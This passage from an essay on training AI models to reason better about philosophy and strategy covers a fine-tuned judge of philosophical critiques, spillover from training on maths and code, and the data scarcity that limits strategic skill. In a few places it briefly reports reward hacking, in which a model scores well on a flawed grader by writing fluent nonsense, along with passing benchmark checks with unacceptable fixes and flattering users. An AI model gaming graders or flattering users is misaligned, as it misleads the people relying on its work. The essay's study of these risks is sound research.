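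The expert's rating on the ten-digit scale is r, and σ sets the width of the curve. If r is 7 and σ is 1, for example, the target gives 7 a probability of about 0.40, 6 and 8 about 0.24 each, and 5 and 9 about 0.05 each. The model's penalty is then much smaller for a rating of 6 than for a rating of 0, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways. In every case, fine-tuning improved the model's ranking of the test critiques, and it closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The main runs went through the training data three times. In a follow-up on one split, the researchers trained for longer, with these errors:

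| Language of the critiques | Before fine-tuning | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run halved the error with only 262 training critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes per rating, an expert could rate that many in about 22 to 66 hours, though long critiques would take more time. A model seems unlikely to learn philosophy from so few examples. It probably already had much of the ability and learned to apply it to the rating task, as the researchers also believe. They don't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

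Most of the improvement came from how the model scored bad critiques. In one test set, the experts had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 29% of these a score of at least 0.9, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. Afterwards, it gave none of either kind such a high score. The 29% figure somewhat exaggerates the original weakness, because the researchers had used other models to filter the model-written critiques, and this filtering favoured ones likely to fool a model.

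A judge could improve by learning to penalise the style of machine-written text. The researchers tested this by rewording the critiques, and the fine-tuned model kept its advantage. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still depend on other superficial features, such as the type of objection.

The researchers have not yet used the judge to train a model that writes arguments. They expect reward hacking when they do, meaning that the model will find ways to score well without arguing better. Before fine-tuning, the judge often rated fluent nonsense as strong criticism, so a model trained on its scores could have earned high rewards by writing it. Fine-tuning eliminated these errors on the dataset, but a model in training would keep producing new text that the judge rates wrongly.

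After each round, developers could have experts rate a sample of the new model's arguments, then retrain the judge on those ratings. Rating 300 arguments at ten minutes each would take 50 hours per round, which an AI company can afford. It's a harder problem when a model argues better than the experts, because they may then reject good arguments that they don't understand.

It is also unclear which experts a judge should copy. Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics may be even harder to grade than other conceptual work. The standards for doing it well may also be specific to humans rather than objectively correct. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant suggests testing AIs on philosophical questions where people are confident of the right view. Another replies that people should also ask whether the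 AIs' rules of argument are plausible in themselves. A judge trained only on ratings could match the experts on every test question and still follow a rule that none of them would accept.

### Spillover from mathematics and code

Developers may not need a special method for improving philosophical reasoning if training on checkable tasks already improves it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, RLVR on mathematics gave a small model a large part of the gain that direct training on open-ended requests did. A model that has learned to check its steps in mathematics might also notice a contradiction in an argument about free will.

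How much carries over may depend on the form of the questions. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same scientific topics with three kinds of answer. Their scores on two multiple-choice tests were:

| Kind of answer in training | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Multiple choice | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Number | 46.1 | 43.5 |
| Formula or other mathematical object | 45.5 | 43.6 |

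Training on multiple-choice questions gave the worst results, even on multiple-choice tests. The team suggest that models learned to work backwards from the options instead of deriving an answer. Turning legal and ethical discussions into multiple-choice questions may therefore improve models' general reasoning less than developers hope.

Models may also fail to use a skill in an unfamiliar setting. One researcher reports that older Claude Sonnet models sometimes wrote things like "because 0>1, it's better to take action A" when working on decision theory, but did not remember them making such simple arithmetic mistakes in other contexts. If a model has rarely combined arithmetic with decision theory in training, a few examples might be enough to teach it to do so.

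Spillover is less promising as a source of original ideas. RLVR can make a model more inventive at mathematics because a checker can identify a clever solution even if only one attempt in a million succeeds, and training then makes that solution more likely. A grader of philosophical arguments makes mistakes, so if important new ideas are that rare, nearly all of its rewards would go to bad arguments.

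### Can developers improve conceptual reasoning selectively?

Cooper and colleagues would like conceptual reasoning to improve ahead of more dangerous skills. They expect AI to do much of the work of reducing AI risk, and much of that work relies on argument. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description for a research fellowship, says the project aims to improve valuable skills that ordinary training will not improve much. Such training might make some of them worse, for instance by teaching models to flatter users. The project involves building datasets and trying out ways to train on them.

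Critics doubt that developers can improve these skills without speeding up AI research in general. Current models do both AI research and philosophy badly for some of the same reasons, including poor judgement when there is no clear answer. Fixing this for philosophy might also help a company choose better experiments or invent new kinds of neural network.

Methods can also spread from one subject to others. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a model's answers. The method worked in many subjects and helped inspire the reasoning models that followed, though at first it looked like a small trick for getting more out of existing models. If a new method brought out better philosophical reasoning, companies would try it on everything else.

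Critics see a tension in the case for selective improvement. Its supporters say that progress on conceptual reasoning would be easy because companies have neglected it, but also that their work would hardly speed up AI because companies have already found the easy improvements. These claims are hard to reconcile if conceptual reasoning is important for AI research.

Supporters answer that the skills overlap only partly, so getting better at moral philosophy doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting which experiment will work. They compare this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few speakers. The model could become much better at debating ethics in Ainu without getting any better at it in English.

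They also distinguish between training methods and training data. The same method would work for both philosophy and chip design, but a thousand ratings of philosophical arguments would be of little use to someone designing a chip. Where a company can check results automatically, it has little reason to use a less reliable grader, so better graders should help philosophy more than they help mathematics.

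The two sides disagree mostly about how far skills carry over from one kind of task to another, and existing experiments partly support both. Training on open-ended requests improved Yin and colleagues' model at mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If philosophical training had similar effects, it would not favour philosophical reasoning over other skills. But much of the gain in Yin and colleagues' experiment probably came from learning to give complete answers, which a modern model already does.

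Researchers could run a better test by measuring how well the trained judge plans experiments and writes code before and after fine-tuning. If its errors on philosophical critiques halved while these other skills stayed the same, that would be the selective improvement that critics doubt. But it would only show improvement at judging arguments, and writing good arguments might require broader skills.

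### Missing data on strategy

Strategy has a different problem, which is a lack of data to practise on, according to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). Reed argues that models learn what they can practise and that the data for practising most real tasks doesn't exist, so automating AI research inside a company would not quickly produce AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

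Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other tasks, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice. Claude can write convincingly about the game but is not very good at playing it. Similarly, a model could predict every word of a politician's biography and still be unable to win an election.

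Reed considers three ways around this:

- **Learning more from each example.** This doesn't help if there are no relevant examples to learn from.
- **Simulation.** A company can't tell whether a simulated election or market is realistic without comparing it with a real one. People's preferences also become known only when they act on them, so no amount of intelligence would let a company simulate them beforehand.
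- **Learning on the job.** A model might enter an unfamiliar situation and learn quickly, as people do. But to develop a good method for this, researchers would need a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Reed points out that scores can mislead even in programming. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass automatic grading. A company that can't fully trust its programming tests should trust scores from a simulated trade war even less.

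The experiment with simulated negotiations fits this argument, because practice in one setting helped mainly in others with a similar structure.

However, relevant data does exist for some kinds of strategy. Forecasters can practise on questions that have already resolved, and AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Memoirs, court records and leaked documents describe some real decisions in detail. If there are 1,000 useful records, a model that learns 100 times as much from each as today's models do would learn as much as they would from 100,000.

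In the best reply to Reed's essay, a reader accepts that models need real-world experience but predicts that they will soon get it. The reader argues that companies will first deploy AI where this is easy, and that the data from those uses will improve later models. The reader adds that the ability to generalise might improve suddenly, as when small networks switch from memorising examples to following a general rule. If so, nobody knows how much data that would take.

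This reply is convincing for decisions that people make often. Suppose a new negotiating strategy succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A company would need to try each strategy about 1,600 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An online retailer bargaining with suppliers or customers could do that in a day. A government deciding whether to restrict an export may face a comparable choice only a few times in a generation.

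Reed's argument applies much less to philosophy because there, as in code, the text is the work itself. A related reason for optimism, given in Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, is that philosophy does not require contact with the physical world, so a model can practise it without waiting for an experiment or an election. The essay estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. However, philosophy lacks a way to tell which attempts went well.

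### What to expect if pretraining is neutral

If pretraining is neutral, it has improved conceptual and strategic skills about as much as checkable ones, and the gap comes from later training. If it favours checkable tasks, base models already have a gap of their own. The two possibilities suggest different results for each source of progress:

| Source of progress | If pretraining is neutral | If pretraining favours checkable tasks |
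|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining with the same mix | Base models improve about as much at judging arguments as at mathematics | Mathematics pulls further ahead with each new base model |
| Transcripts of expert discussion | A modest benefit, because models already have most of the skills | A large benefit if the cause is a shortage of good text, and a small one if the cause is the objective |
| Rewards computed from ordinary text | Thinking helps models predict arguments about as much as proofs | Thinking helps mainly where facts or calculations determine the next word |
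| Model graders | A few hundred ratings bring out much better arguments | Progress is slow because models seldom write an argument worth rewarding |
| Spillover from mathematics and code | Good working habits are enough to improve philosophy and strategy | Gains stay mostly within technical subjects |
| Records of real decisions | Models quickly turn experience into better strategy | Models need many records before their strategy improves |

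The trained judge's rapid improvement looks more like the neutral case, but judging a critique is easier than writing one. The researchers' next step is to train a model to write arguments that the judge rates highly. That would test the prediction about graders more directly, as long as experts who had no part in training the judge also rated the arguments.
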